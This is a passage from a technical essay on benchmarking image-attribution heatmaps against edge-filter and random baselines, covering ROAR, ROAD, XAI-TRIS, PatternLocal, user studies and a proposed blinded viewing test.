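6. **Include the places where a mark could have been.** If one class has a mark at the top and the other at the bottom, a network can recognise the second class by the empty space at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure the share of importance in all the areas that any mark could change. They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species with random labels, and 70 of them exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, which is possible only by using the marks. Nearly all the importance should then have fallen in those areas, but no method achieved this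 consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution from many combinations of regions. When the areas covered 40 per cent of the image, it put 69 per cent of the importance there on average, while a random map would have put 40.

7. **Compare networks on identical images.** A difference between two networks' maps of the same image can't come from the image alone. Yang and Kim score a method by how much more importance it gives an object when the network needs that object. In the cat and dog study, the corresponding difference for LRP-αβ is 2.0 − 1.7 = 0.3. That 0.3, and not the 2.0, is the evidence that the map reflects the shortcut, and its size should be judged against the effect on the output measured in step 4.

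## Using an edge filter as the score to beat

Most benchmarks give each attribution method a score, which means little unless we can compare it with the score of a map made without the network. The usual reference is a map of random numbers, but for photographs this can be very easy to beat. Suppose a bird covers 20 per cent of a picture, and a benchmark measures the share of a map's importance that falls on the bird. A random map scores about 20 per cent. If the sky behind the bird is blank, a Sobel map scores nearly 100 per cent. An attribution method that scores 70 per cent beats the random map but does worse than the Sobel map, which comes from a fixed filter and doesn't use the network.

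A saliency map needs only some information about the image to beat random scores, but it needs information that contours alone don't provide to beat an edge baseline. The edge baseline is therefore stricter when a benchmark rewards maps for marking visible objects, though random scores can be harder to beat when a benchmark deletes pixels.

### Removing pixels and retraining

In a simple deletion test, the network has to classify photographs with missing pixels, a kind of image it never saw in training. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked out a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and a trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the drop came from the images' unfamiliar look rather than lost information.

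Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains new networks on the altered images. An attribution method first ranks the pixels of every training and test image. Hooker and colleagues then replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the mean colour, train five ResNet-50 networks from scratch and average their accuracy on test images altered in the same way. A larger drop in accuracy means a better ranking, because the removed pixels held more information about the label.

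They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative. The worst possible ranking removes the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but when the model was retrained, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 had been removed.

The main experiments used ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes), with random scores and a Sobel filter as controls. The supplementary table gives these accuracies, in per cent, after removal of the top 90 per cent of pixels:

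| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

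The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than Sobel, and Sobel did worse than random. The methods were closer when fewer pixels were removed. Hooker and colleagues write that the three basic methods were worse than random at every level of removal, but their table contains exceptions. With 10 per cent of pixels removed, guided backpropagation beat both controls on all three datasets, though by less than two points.

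SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, here applied to the plain gradient, far outperformed both controls. SmoothGrad-Squared works like SmoothGrad but squares each gradient $g$ before averaging over the noisy copies of the image (15 here). Its relation to VarGrad is

$$E[g^2]=\text{Var}(g)+(E[g])^2$$

so the two methods give nearly the same map when the average gradient is close to zero. In ordinary SmoothGrad, positive and negative values can cancel. A pixel with gradients of 3 and −3 scores 0 with SmoothGrad and 9 with SmoothGrad-Squared. When SmoothGrad chose the pixels to remove on Birdsnap, the new networks still reached 65.02 per cent, barely less than with intact photographs.

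The sign of the scores also affects how the basic methods compare with Sobel. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed score, so a pixel with a large negative gradient counted as unimportant and stayed in the image. Sobel strengths are never negative, so their ranking avoids this problem. When the researchers squared the scores before ranking, which gives the same order as taking absolute values, the three basic methods did slightly better than random. Random removal did more damage than Sobel at the 90 per cent level, so the squared rankings should have beaten Sobel there too. The poor result applies to signed rankings, not to the absolute-value maps people often look at.

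### A control for connected regions

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may lead partly because of the shape of the regions they remove. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels are largely redundant, so a random tenth of a photograph still gives a coarse version of the whole picture. Removing one large connected area leaves only its surroundings.

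The reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest, is less favourable to VarGrad. On ImageNet, networks trained on VarGrad's top tenth of pixels reached 53.38 per cent accuracy, compared with 63.60 for a random tenth, 65.79 for Sobel's top tenth and 70.38 for integrated gradients' top tenth. On the other two datasets, VarGrad beat the random and Sobel controls but not integrated gradients. Hooker and colleagues consider the reverse test less informative because it separates the methods less clearly. Still, a blurred Sobel map or a blob in the centre of the image would have been a useful extra control in ROAR, to measure how much accuracy falls simply because the removed pixels form a connected region.

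### The shape of the removed pixels

ROAR fills all the removed pixels with one colour, so their pattern can reveal the class, as with DiffROAR. Rong, Leemann and colleagues analysed this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). In their example, the label is whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution method marks the object, ROAR blanks it out, and the new network learns the label from the position of the blank area. Accuracy stays high, so the method gets a bad score.

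Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the image after filling. Rong and colleagues split the result into three parts:

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. The left side largely determines the accuracy that a new network can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what ROAR should measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information that the mask adds when the filled image is already known.

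If left and right are equally common, the label carries one bit of information. Once the object is removed, the remaining pixels contribute 0 bits and the mask contributes 1. A single fill colour makes the mask visible, so the third term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling hid the mask completely, the third term would be 1 and the total 0, so the new network could only guess.

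Edge-like rankings are especially prone to this leak. Painting the top pixels of a Sobel map in one colour produces something like a line drawing, and a network may well recognise a bird from it. A random mask contains no class information, so ROAR's comparison with random scores is biased against edge maps and attribution methods that produce similar maps.

The Sobel filter's results fit this explanation. Removing the 90 per cent of pixels with the strongest edges leaves the flattest tenth of the image. This tenth gave higher accuracy than a random tenth on all three datasets, and on ImageNet it did as well as the tenth with the strongest edges (65.94 and 65.79 per cent). The colours of the flat areas may have helped, but the pattern of remaining pixels also shows where those areas end.

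The leak can't explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because it raises accuracy, and theirs was very low.

Rong and colleagues propose ROAD, the benchmark used to score faithfulness in the study of adversarially trained networks discussed earlier. ROAD fills the removed pixels by interpolating between their neighbours and adding noise, which makes the mask hard to detect. It also skips the retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99 per cent. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this kind of filling works only for images.

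Interpolation puts thin edge maps at a different disadvantage. If we remove the two pixels at the step in the earlier row 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90 and interpolate, we get 10, 10, 37, 63, 90, 90. The edge is softer but still there. A Sobel map widened by a few pixels would remove more of it and probably be a harder baseline to beat.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) left ROAR out of their comparison in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, partly because of the leak through the mask and partly because the new network, as with DiffROAR, may use different parts of the image from the original network.

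### Shapes hidden in noise

If we already know which pixels are relevant, we don't need to delete any. Clark, Rick Wilming and Stefan Haufe built the benchmark XAI-TRIS by hiding tetrominoes (shapes made of four square blocks, as in Tetris) in grey images of 64 × 64 pixels. It has four scenarios, with 40,000 images for each type of background. In two of them, a T near the top left indicates one class and an L near the bottom right indicates the other. In the third, the T or L can be anywhere and in any of four orientations. In the fourth, every image contains both shapes, and the class depends on whether their contrasts with the background have the same or opposite signs.

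The background is independent noise at each pixel, smooth noise or an ImageNet photograph. The benchmark tests 16 attribution methods on linear models, fully connected networks and convolutional networks. The four baseline maps, which don't use a model, are the Sobel-filtered image, the Laplace-filtered image, random numbers and the image itself.

One measure of quality is the share of importance that falls on the shape. Another is based on the earth mover's distance (EMD), which is how far the importance would have to move, on average, to cover the shape evenly:

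$$\text{score}=1-\frac{\text{average distance moved}}{\text{longest distance in the image}}$$

The longest distance in a 64 × 64 image is 89 pixels, so a map that misplaces importance by an average of 9 pixels still scores 0.90. Small differences in this score can therefore matter.

With smooth noise in the background, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in the third and fourth scenarios. Smooth noise makes the task harder for attribution methods, because background pixels can act as suppressor variables, but easier for an edge filter. For example, a one-dimensional Laplace filter, (1, −2, 1), gives responses of up to 0.4 in size on a slightly blurred edge with the values 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8, 1, 1. On a smooth wave that swings between 0 and 1 every 60 pixels, it gives at most about 0.005, so the wave almost disappears. If the background instead consists of independent random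 values between 0 and 1, typical responses are around 0.7, which hides the edge and can make the filter useless as a baseline.

Clark advises taking the results for the movable shape "with a pinch of salt". The benchmark sets the contrast of the shapes high enough for the networks to reach at least 80 per cent accuracy, and a movable shape needs a lot of contrast. On smooth noise, the shape had a weight of 0.375 in the mixture, compared with 0.02 in the simplest scenario, so it stood out far more than objects in photographs usually do. Both types of network were over 99 per cent accurate on these images, so a fainter shape might have been enough to reach 80 per cent. The maps in this scenario were also generally much better for convolutional networks than for fully connected ones, which few people would choose for recognising movable shapes. The concern about contrast applies less to the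 scenario with both shapes, where the weight was only 0.1.

The movable shapes are only 4 pixels thick, so every pixel in them is within two pixels of an edge. A slightly blurred outline nearly fills such a shape, which gives an edge filter an advantage it would not have on a large object. The definition of the relevant pixels doesn't itself seem to favour edges, because it includes the whole shape. In a comparison of four idealised maps, the one that marked only the outline had the worst EMD score.

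### PatternLocal and the edge filters

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, kept Sobel and Laplace as baselines when they tested a new method, PatternLocal. It starts with a linear approximation of the network around one image, for example from LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the image. If $w$ holds the weights of the linear model, its output is $\tilde y=w\cdot x$. PatternLocal then measures how each feature varies with this output across similar training images:

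$$a_j=\frac{\text{Cov}(x_j,\tilde y)}{\text{Var}(\tilde y)+\lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ stabilises the estimate. In the earlier example of a watermark across two pixels, the model computed $S=x_A-x_B$, so its weights are 1 and −1. The watermark cancels, so the output depends only on the dog. Pixel B contains only the watermark, so PatternLocal gives it a score of zero if the watermark and the dog vary independently.

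On the XAI-TRIS images, with a fully connected network, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods in the scenarios with a movable shape and with both shapes. But when the movable shape was on smooth noise, PatternLocal only matched the Sobel and Laplace filters or did worse, even though it had been tuned and they had no settings to tune. The tuning tried 200 settings for each dataset and network and scored them against the known relevant pixels of the validation images.

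Gjølbye and colleagues attribute the filters' success to the sharp lines of the shapes, and write that this advantage doesn't carry over to more complex backgrounds. As evidence they give brain scans with artificial lesions, classified by a convolutional network. The table shows the earth mover's distance as a fraction of the longest distance in the image, so lower is better:

| | All importance | Only importance above 0.9 |
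|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Laplace | 0.131 | 0.185 |
| Sobel | 0.137 | 0.276 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.171 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.124 | 0.167 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |

Whether PatternLocal beats an edge filter on these scans depends on whether a threshold is used to count only the highest scores. In the first column, both filters beat PatternLocal. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to PatternLocal and LIME scoring whole patches, many of which receive a little importance. They consider it more realistic to use the threshold, and PatternLocal then does best. But by their other measure, the share of importance outside the lesions, integrated gradients did better than PatternLocal even with the threshold (0.54 against 0.83), although its results varied a lot between images.

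In the first column, the plain gradient beats the Laplace filter by only 0.007. The longest distance in these 128 × 128 images is about 180 pixels, so the gradient's importance is on average 22 pixels from where it should be, and the filter's is 24.

### Controls for an AI-image detector

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) includes random noise, a blob in the centre of the image and an edge map as controls in every comparison. The detector is used to identify AI-generated photographs in customers' marketplace reviews. A map passes the deletion test if it lowers the detector's score more than a control does on the same images and the uncertainty interval for the difference is entirely above zero.

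They compared 15 attribution methods, the centre map and the edge map with random noise. Of these 17 maps, 12 had an advantage over noise on photographs with a local AI edit, and 8 did on fully generated photographs. The centre map, the edge map and every variant of Grad-CAM had no advantage on either kind of image. No map had an advantage for an earlier version of the detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. Whether a method beats noise can therefore depend on the model it explains.

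Random noise was again a harder control to beat than edges in a deletion test. The traces of AI generation are spread over the whole picture, so object outlines may be a poor guide to them. When Kuturin and colleagues instead measured how well the maps located the edited region, the map they selected had the best score, but was only level with the centre blob.

### Choosing a baseline and reporting the margin

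Gevaert and colleagues recommend random scores as the default baseline and suggest an edge detector, among other options, where the use case calls for it. Heatmaps of photographs nearly always call for one, since contours are the most obvious thing for a map to copy. But no single control was the hardest to beat in all these benchmarks, so it is safest to include an edge map, the photograph itself, random scores and a centre blob, and to compare each method with whichever does best. Clark and colleagues included the first two in the watermark study. The edge map and the heatmap should match in resolution and normalization, as in the earlier procedure for checking a heatmap. Otherwise the method may win or lose because of its format, as happened with the signed rankings in ROAR.

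The comparison should then be made image by image, because some images are much easier than others. Gevaert and colleagues generate one random map per image, compare every method with it on that image and apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the differences. Suppose that a method's scores on ten images differ from the edge map's by these invented amounts, in percentage points:

+12, +9, +8, +7, +5, +4, +3, +2, −1, −6

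The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring sign, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. Here −1 has rank 1 and −6 has rank 6, so the sum is 7. If the method and the filter were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. Only 19 of the 1,024 possible combinations of signs give a sum of 7 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 19/1,024 ≈ 0.037. If the scores range from 20 to 90 per cent, an unpaired comparison of the two averages would not detect a difference this small.

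A p-value alone isn't enough, because with thousands of images even a trivial advantage becomes statistically significant. The median difference here is 4.5 points, and the method beats the filter on 8 images out of 10. Both numbers belong in the report, along with an uncertainty interval. Near-duplicate images make the interval too narrow. Kuturin and colleagues used 368 edited photographs of only 217 scenes, so they resampled whole scenes instead of single images. The margin may also not hold on other data. Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, a slower version that averages over several reference images. By most measures, DeepSHAP scored better on 60 to 80 per cent of ImageNet images but worse on most MNIST images.

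Finally, the ground truth may itself favour edges. Scoring the edge map before any attribution method can help check this. If the edge map does far better than random, the relevant pixels are probably easy to find from contours alone, as with the thin tetrominoes. Scoring an outline of the relevant region as if it were a heatmap shows how much credit the benchmark gives for edges. The ground truth can also be wrong. Kuturin and colleagues found that for one editing tool, a median of 34.5 per cent of the changed area was outside the region marked for editing, compared with about 1 per cent or less for two others. A heatmap that correctly marked the changes outside that region would lose points.

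If the edge map does score well, the evaluator can add clutter with sharp edges outside the relevant region, like the twigs around the bird, and retrain the network on those images. The edge map's score will fall. If the attribution method's score falls about as much, its earlier success probably came from the same contours.

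## Why people looking at heatmaps missed the problem

The researchers who introduced DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad judged their heatmaps largely by eye, and a heatmap made of image structure usually looks right. All three methods were in use before Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with an edge detector's output in 2018, even though a Sobel edge map is easy to compute.

### How researchers judged the first methods

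Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, presented DeconvNet mainly through pictures. For a random subset of feature maps, they projected the nine strongest activations back to pixels and showed the projections next to the corresponding image patches. They used these pictures to infer what each feature map responded to. In one case, the patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections suggested that the feature map responded to grass in the background.

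As a test, they also moved a grey square across three photographs and recorded the activity of the strongest feature map in layer 5. The activity fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection, and they took this as validation of their other pictures too. The test confirms that the projection is in the right place, but not that its lines mean anything, because an edge map of the same patch would also have passed.

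A picture can correctly show what activates one unit without explaining the classifier's prediction. In the same experiment, the strongest feature map for a photograph of a car responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the feature map responded to faces, while the classifier depended on a dog.

Looking at pictures did lead Zeiler and Fergus to a better network. They noticed artefacts caused by the large steps between filter positions in an existing network's first layer, so they reduced the step from 4 pixels to 2 and the filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7. They could check whether these changes helped by measuring classification performance, which improved.

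Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation near the end of a paper about simplifying network architectures. They reported classification errors to a hundredth of a per cent, but compared the maps only by eye, on examples. They pointed to a "striking difference in image quality" and listed sharper visualizations as the method's merit. They also wrote that it made reconstructions significantly more accurate, but did not measure this. However, they called the pictures reconstructions and wanted to see what the higher layers respond to, and sharpness is a reasonable goal for that, though a poor one for explaining a prediction.

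Smilkov and colleagues were more systematic. They inspected a random sample of 200 images and put more than 200 examples online, so readers didn't have to rely on a few selected pictures. SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients. But the researchers also chose the noise level by appearance, balancing sharpness against keeping the structure of the original image. A copy of the photograph would do very well by that standard. Where legibility matters most, they suggested training the network on noisy images, which changes the model to get a better-looking map.

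Their paper contained several signs of the problem. It warned that multiplying the gradient by the image can turn a black-and-white edge in the photograph into an edge in the map, even if the gradient has none. It also noted that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps for some photographs, failed on others, and seemed the worst at separating two objects in one image. A reader in 2017 who gave that last observation more weight than sharpness would have had reason to distrust guided backpropagation.

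The preference for good-looking maps has lasted. In their 2023 textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues still recommend SmoothGrad's maps as "more aligned with human expectations" and more interpretable than plain gradient maps.

### Papers that relied on examples alone

A survey, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), says that a major limitation of visualization methods is that people interpret the pictures subjectively, and that these people are typically the ones who developed the method. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) collected 606 papers from 2014 to 2020 from twelve major computer science conferences. Of these, 312 introduced an explanation method, and 33 per cent of those, about 100 papers, offered only example explanations as evidence.

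Fifty-eight per cent of the papers included a quantitative evaluation, and 22 per cent included a study with people. Less than a quarter of those studies, or about 5 per cent of all the papers, involved domain experts. The share of papers that relied on examples alone fell over the years. These figures cover every kind of explanation, including decision rules and text, so the figures for heatmaps may differ.

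Papers that reported numbers didn't necessarily test faithfulness either. Of these, 73 measured only one property, often how well an explanation agrees with existing knowledge and beliefs, which Nauta and colleagues call coherence. A typical example is comparing a heatmap with the region people expect to matter, which measures plausibility.

### Why image structure looks like an explanation

Adebayo and colleagues warn that people who see highlighted edges as the explanation of a prediction risk confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. A viewer usually sees the heatmap next to the photograph and its label. Once someone has read "bird", a bright line along the beak looks like the reason for the answer. The line would look just as convincing if the network had relied on the sky. Viewers know that beaks identify birds, so they assume the network used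 the beak, although the map shows only that the beak is bright.

The problem is easy to miss in photographs because people tend to put their subject in the middle of the frame, and the subject often fills much of it. A map that highlights strong contours near the centre will therefore often look like a drawing of the labelled object.

Heatmaps that show only absolute values hide the signs of the attributions, and those signs could raise doubts about the map. After weight randomization, the bird stayed visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, and the change showed mainly in the signs.

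The choice of examples also made the problem easier to miss. Suppose a method gives a plausible map for 30 per cent of photographs. If an author picks six photographs at random, the chance that all six maps look plausible is less than one in a thousand ($0.3^6\approx0.0007$). But an author who has tried the method on 200 photographs has about 60 plausible maps to choose from, and can fill a figure with them without meaning to mislead anyone.

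Maps that look wrong are also easy to excuse. Nauta and colleagues point out that we can't tell from looking at a map whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. People can therefore credit the method when a map looks plausible and blame the model when it doesn't.

### Maps from a network trained on shuffled labels

A saliency map can look plausible even when the model can't classify new images, as with the network that Adebayo and colleagues trained on MNIST digits with shuffled labels. It learned to reproduce more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, but did no better than guessing on new digits.

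The network's maps of a new handwritten zero still looked reasonable. The digit was clearly visible with integrated gradients and gradient times input, and guided backpropagation gave most of it positive scores. An analyst who saw only these maps could easily conclude that the network recognises a zero by its round stroke, although it can't recognise a zero.

The maps may not be wrong, since the strokes are all that a network can use to memorise MNIST images, but the viewer draws the wrong conclusion from them. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could be misled, though they did not test the maps on any analysts. Checking the network's accuracy on new digits would expose the problem immediately. Accuracy is less helpful when a network has learned a shortcut that also works on the test images, which is when people most need the heatmap.

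### Experiments in which people used the maps

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* includes an experiment with 54 participants, who played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw four dog breeds at a time, with the photographs, the model's predictions and heatmaps from one of three methods. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Median ratings for three of the models were:

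| | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model that relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The participants rejected the model trained with wrong labels, overwhelmingly because of its predictions rather than its heatmaps. They were less sure about the model that relied on the background. Most said that its maps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, yet their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended it. Since all of them saw heatmaps, the experiment can't show how they would have rated the models from the predictions alone.

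In a related test, the researchers placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images classified the backgrounds alone with 97 per cent accuracy, and its heatmaps put weight on the background, which was a clue to the problem. The researchers compared these maps with random noise, but an edge map would have been a stricter control because bamboo is full of sharp lines.

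The fault the participants faced was at least easy to imagine. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), another paper by Adebayo and co-workers, points out that the earlier work assumed a known shortcut, and argues that finding an unknown one is harder. Explanations have often helped people confirm a shortcut they already suspected, but seem to work poorly for unexpected ones. Someone who suspects a copyright tag can look for it and compare images with and without it. A viewer with no suspicion can only judge whether the map looks reasonable, and a map made of the object's contours usually does.

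Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether heatmaps help people decide if a classifier's answer is correct. They recruited 320 lay users, about half for ImageNet photographs and half for Stanford Dogs, a collection of 120 breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the label chosen by a ResNet-34 and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, and each of the others also got one type of visual aid:

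- a Grad-CAM map;
- an extremal perturbation map, which comes from a search for the small set of pixels that gives the class its highest score;
- a map from a salient-object detector, a separate network trained to mark whatever stands out in a picture;
- the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

A third of the photographs were ordinary ones that the classifier got right, a third were ordinary ones that it got wrong, and the researchers had altered the rest to make it fail. The average percentage of correct decisions was:

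| | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The salient-object detector has no access to the classifier, so its maps contain no evidence about the classifier's reasons. On ImageNet, people who used these maps still did about as well as those who used Grad-CAM, and performance did not differ significantly among the three kinds of heatmap. But with about 32 people per group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of up to about four points.

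Heatmaps did help people check the labels of unaltered ImageNet photographs. Nguyen and colleagues weighted the photographs by how often each type occurs in the full dataset, and found that a fixed rule accepting every answer above a certain confidence was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8 per cent. But people with maps from the salient-object detector also beat the rule, so at least some of the benefit probably came from directing attention to the object.

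The benefit disappeared with dog breeds, which few lay users know well. On unaltered photographs, people with confidence scores or heatmaps averaged 76.5 per cent, below the fixed rule's 81.1 per cent. On altered photographs, any visual aid tended to make people agree with the classifier's mistakes. The researchers observed that heatmaps often just highlight the main object, whether the classifier is right or wrong. Machine learning experts did no better with Grad-CAM. The five who used it were right 68 per cent of the time on ImageNet, compared with 77 per cent for the six who saw similar training images, though these groups are too small to settle much.

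Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the maps that located the object best helped people most. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, three common localization scores correlated with people's accuracy at only 0.15 to 0.22. In the other cases, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. The results don't cover the plain gradient, integrated gradients or SHAP. The researchers dropped these methods after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful, so they chose which methods to test partly by how the maps looked.

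Highlighting important inputs has a better record of helping people outside image classification. Nguyen and colleagues list experiments in which highlighting the important words or table entries helped people assign books to categories, judge the sentiment of film reviews, spot fake reviews and predict dangerously low blood oxygen. In at least one case, though, people improved because they accepted more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. For images, Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which integrated gradients did not significantly improve people's guesses of age from photographs of faces. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* describes another study, in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images.

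Asking people how much they like a map is a weaker test than giving them a task. Nauta and colleagues, citing Ancona and colleagues, object that users prefer simple explanations close to what they expect, so a method that follows the network more closely can get lower ratings. The 65 students in the 2026 study by Bhusal and colleagues gave clearly higher ratings to plain gradient maps whose measured faithfulness had barely changed. A task with a right answer avoids part of this problem, but it measures usefulness, and the salient-object detector shows that a map can be useful without being faithful.

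### Scoring "edge detector" by eye

Researchers sometimes try to make visual judgement more rigorous by using a checklist. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* tests three object detectors, each explained by guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad version of both. It scores each combination of detector and method on six criteria, judged by eye on maps from networks with randomized weights. A combination loses one point each if the maps look like the output of an edge detector, highlight only the object of interest or contain artefacts such as checkerboards, and gains a point for each of these that is absent. It also gains one point each if the maps highlight more than one object, differ in texture from the trained network's maps or differ from them in range of values, and loses a point for each of these that is absent. One bonus point brings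 the maximum to 7.

Each mark describes the majority of 15 randomly sampled detections. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with all four methods. SSD scored 5, because its maps resembled edge maps, and Faster R-CNN scored only 1 with guided backpropagation.

With a checklist like this, a person can identify what kind of structure a map contains, which a similarity score can't show. For example, Faster R-CNN's checkerboards kept the SSIM high after randomization even though the pattern had visibly shifted across the image. The checklist also requires authors to look for edges in every map and report them even when the result is unwelcome.

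Judging a map by eye can't show where its edges come from, because a faithful map of an untrained network can contain them too. The paper also confuses the criterion slightly by describing an edge detector as independent of the input image, when it is independent of the model. It doesn't state how many people scored the maps or whether they knew which detector and method had produced each one. Having two people score independently, with real edge maps mixed in, would show whether they mean the same thing by "looks like an edge detector".

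Guided backpropagation's high checklist score of 7 on EfficientDet-D0 is really a score for the plain gradient. The two methods differ only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* acknowledges that they act alike on this detector. This weakens the paper's conclusion that the ability to explain a detector depends more on the detector than on the method.

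### A blinded viewing test

Viewers can test how much they see in a heatmap by trying to pick it out from maps that contain no evidence about the trained network. This test is an illustration, not an established procedure.

1. Draw 80 photographs at random before computing any maps, and include some with cluttered backgrounds.

2. Compute the trained network's map for each photograph. For 40 of them, add an edge map as a decoy. For the other 40, the decoy is a map from an untrained network, made with the same attribution method. Match the resolution, scaling and colours within each pair.

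3. Show each photograph with its two maps in random order, without the predicted label or the source of either map. Ask which map comes from the trained network.

4. Don't reveal the answers until the end. Feedback would teach viewers to spot incidental cues, such as the thickness of the lines.

5. Count the correct answers separately for each kind of decoy.

A viewer who can't tell the maps apart will get about 20 out of 40 right. The probability of getting at least 26 right by luck is

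$$P(X\ge26)=\sum_{k=26}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\frac1{2^{40}}\approx0.040$$

A viewer who guesses on all 40 pairs has a 0.077 probability of getting at least 25 right, so 26 is the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. This threshold applies to a single viewer. If ten people judge the same 40 pairs, their 400 answers are not independent, because some pairs are easier than others.

The separate counts matter because one kind of decoy may be much easier to detect. If 20 of 40 pairs used an untrained map as the decoy and 20 used an edge map, a viewer who spotted every untrained map and guessed the rest would average 30 correct answers. That would look like a clear success, even though the viewer couldn't tell the heatmap from an edge map.

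A score below 26 doesn't prove that the maps are indistinguishable. A viewer who picks the right map 70 per cent of the time in the long run will score 26 or higher in about four tests out of five, but one who is right 60 per cent of the time will do so in only about one out of three.

The untrained decoys are much harder to spot with guided backpropagation than with the plain gradient, which gave Nie and colleagues only noise in an untrained VGG-16. With the plain gradient, a viewer could therefore pass the test just by avoiding the noisy map. Passing shows that training visibly changed the map, but not that the map explains a prediction.

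A harder version of the test uses photographs with two objects. The viewer sees two maps from the same trained network, one for each class, and has to match them to the class names. The threshold is again 26 out of 40. If the maps only traced contours, the viewer would have to guess.
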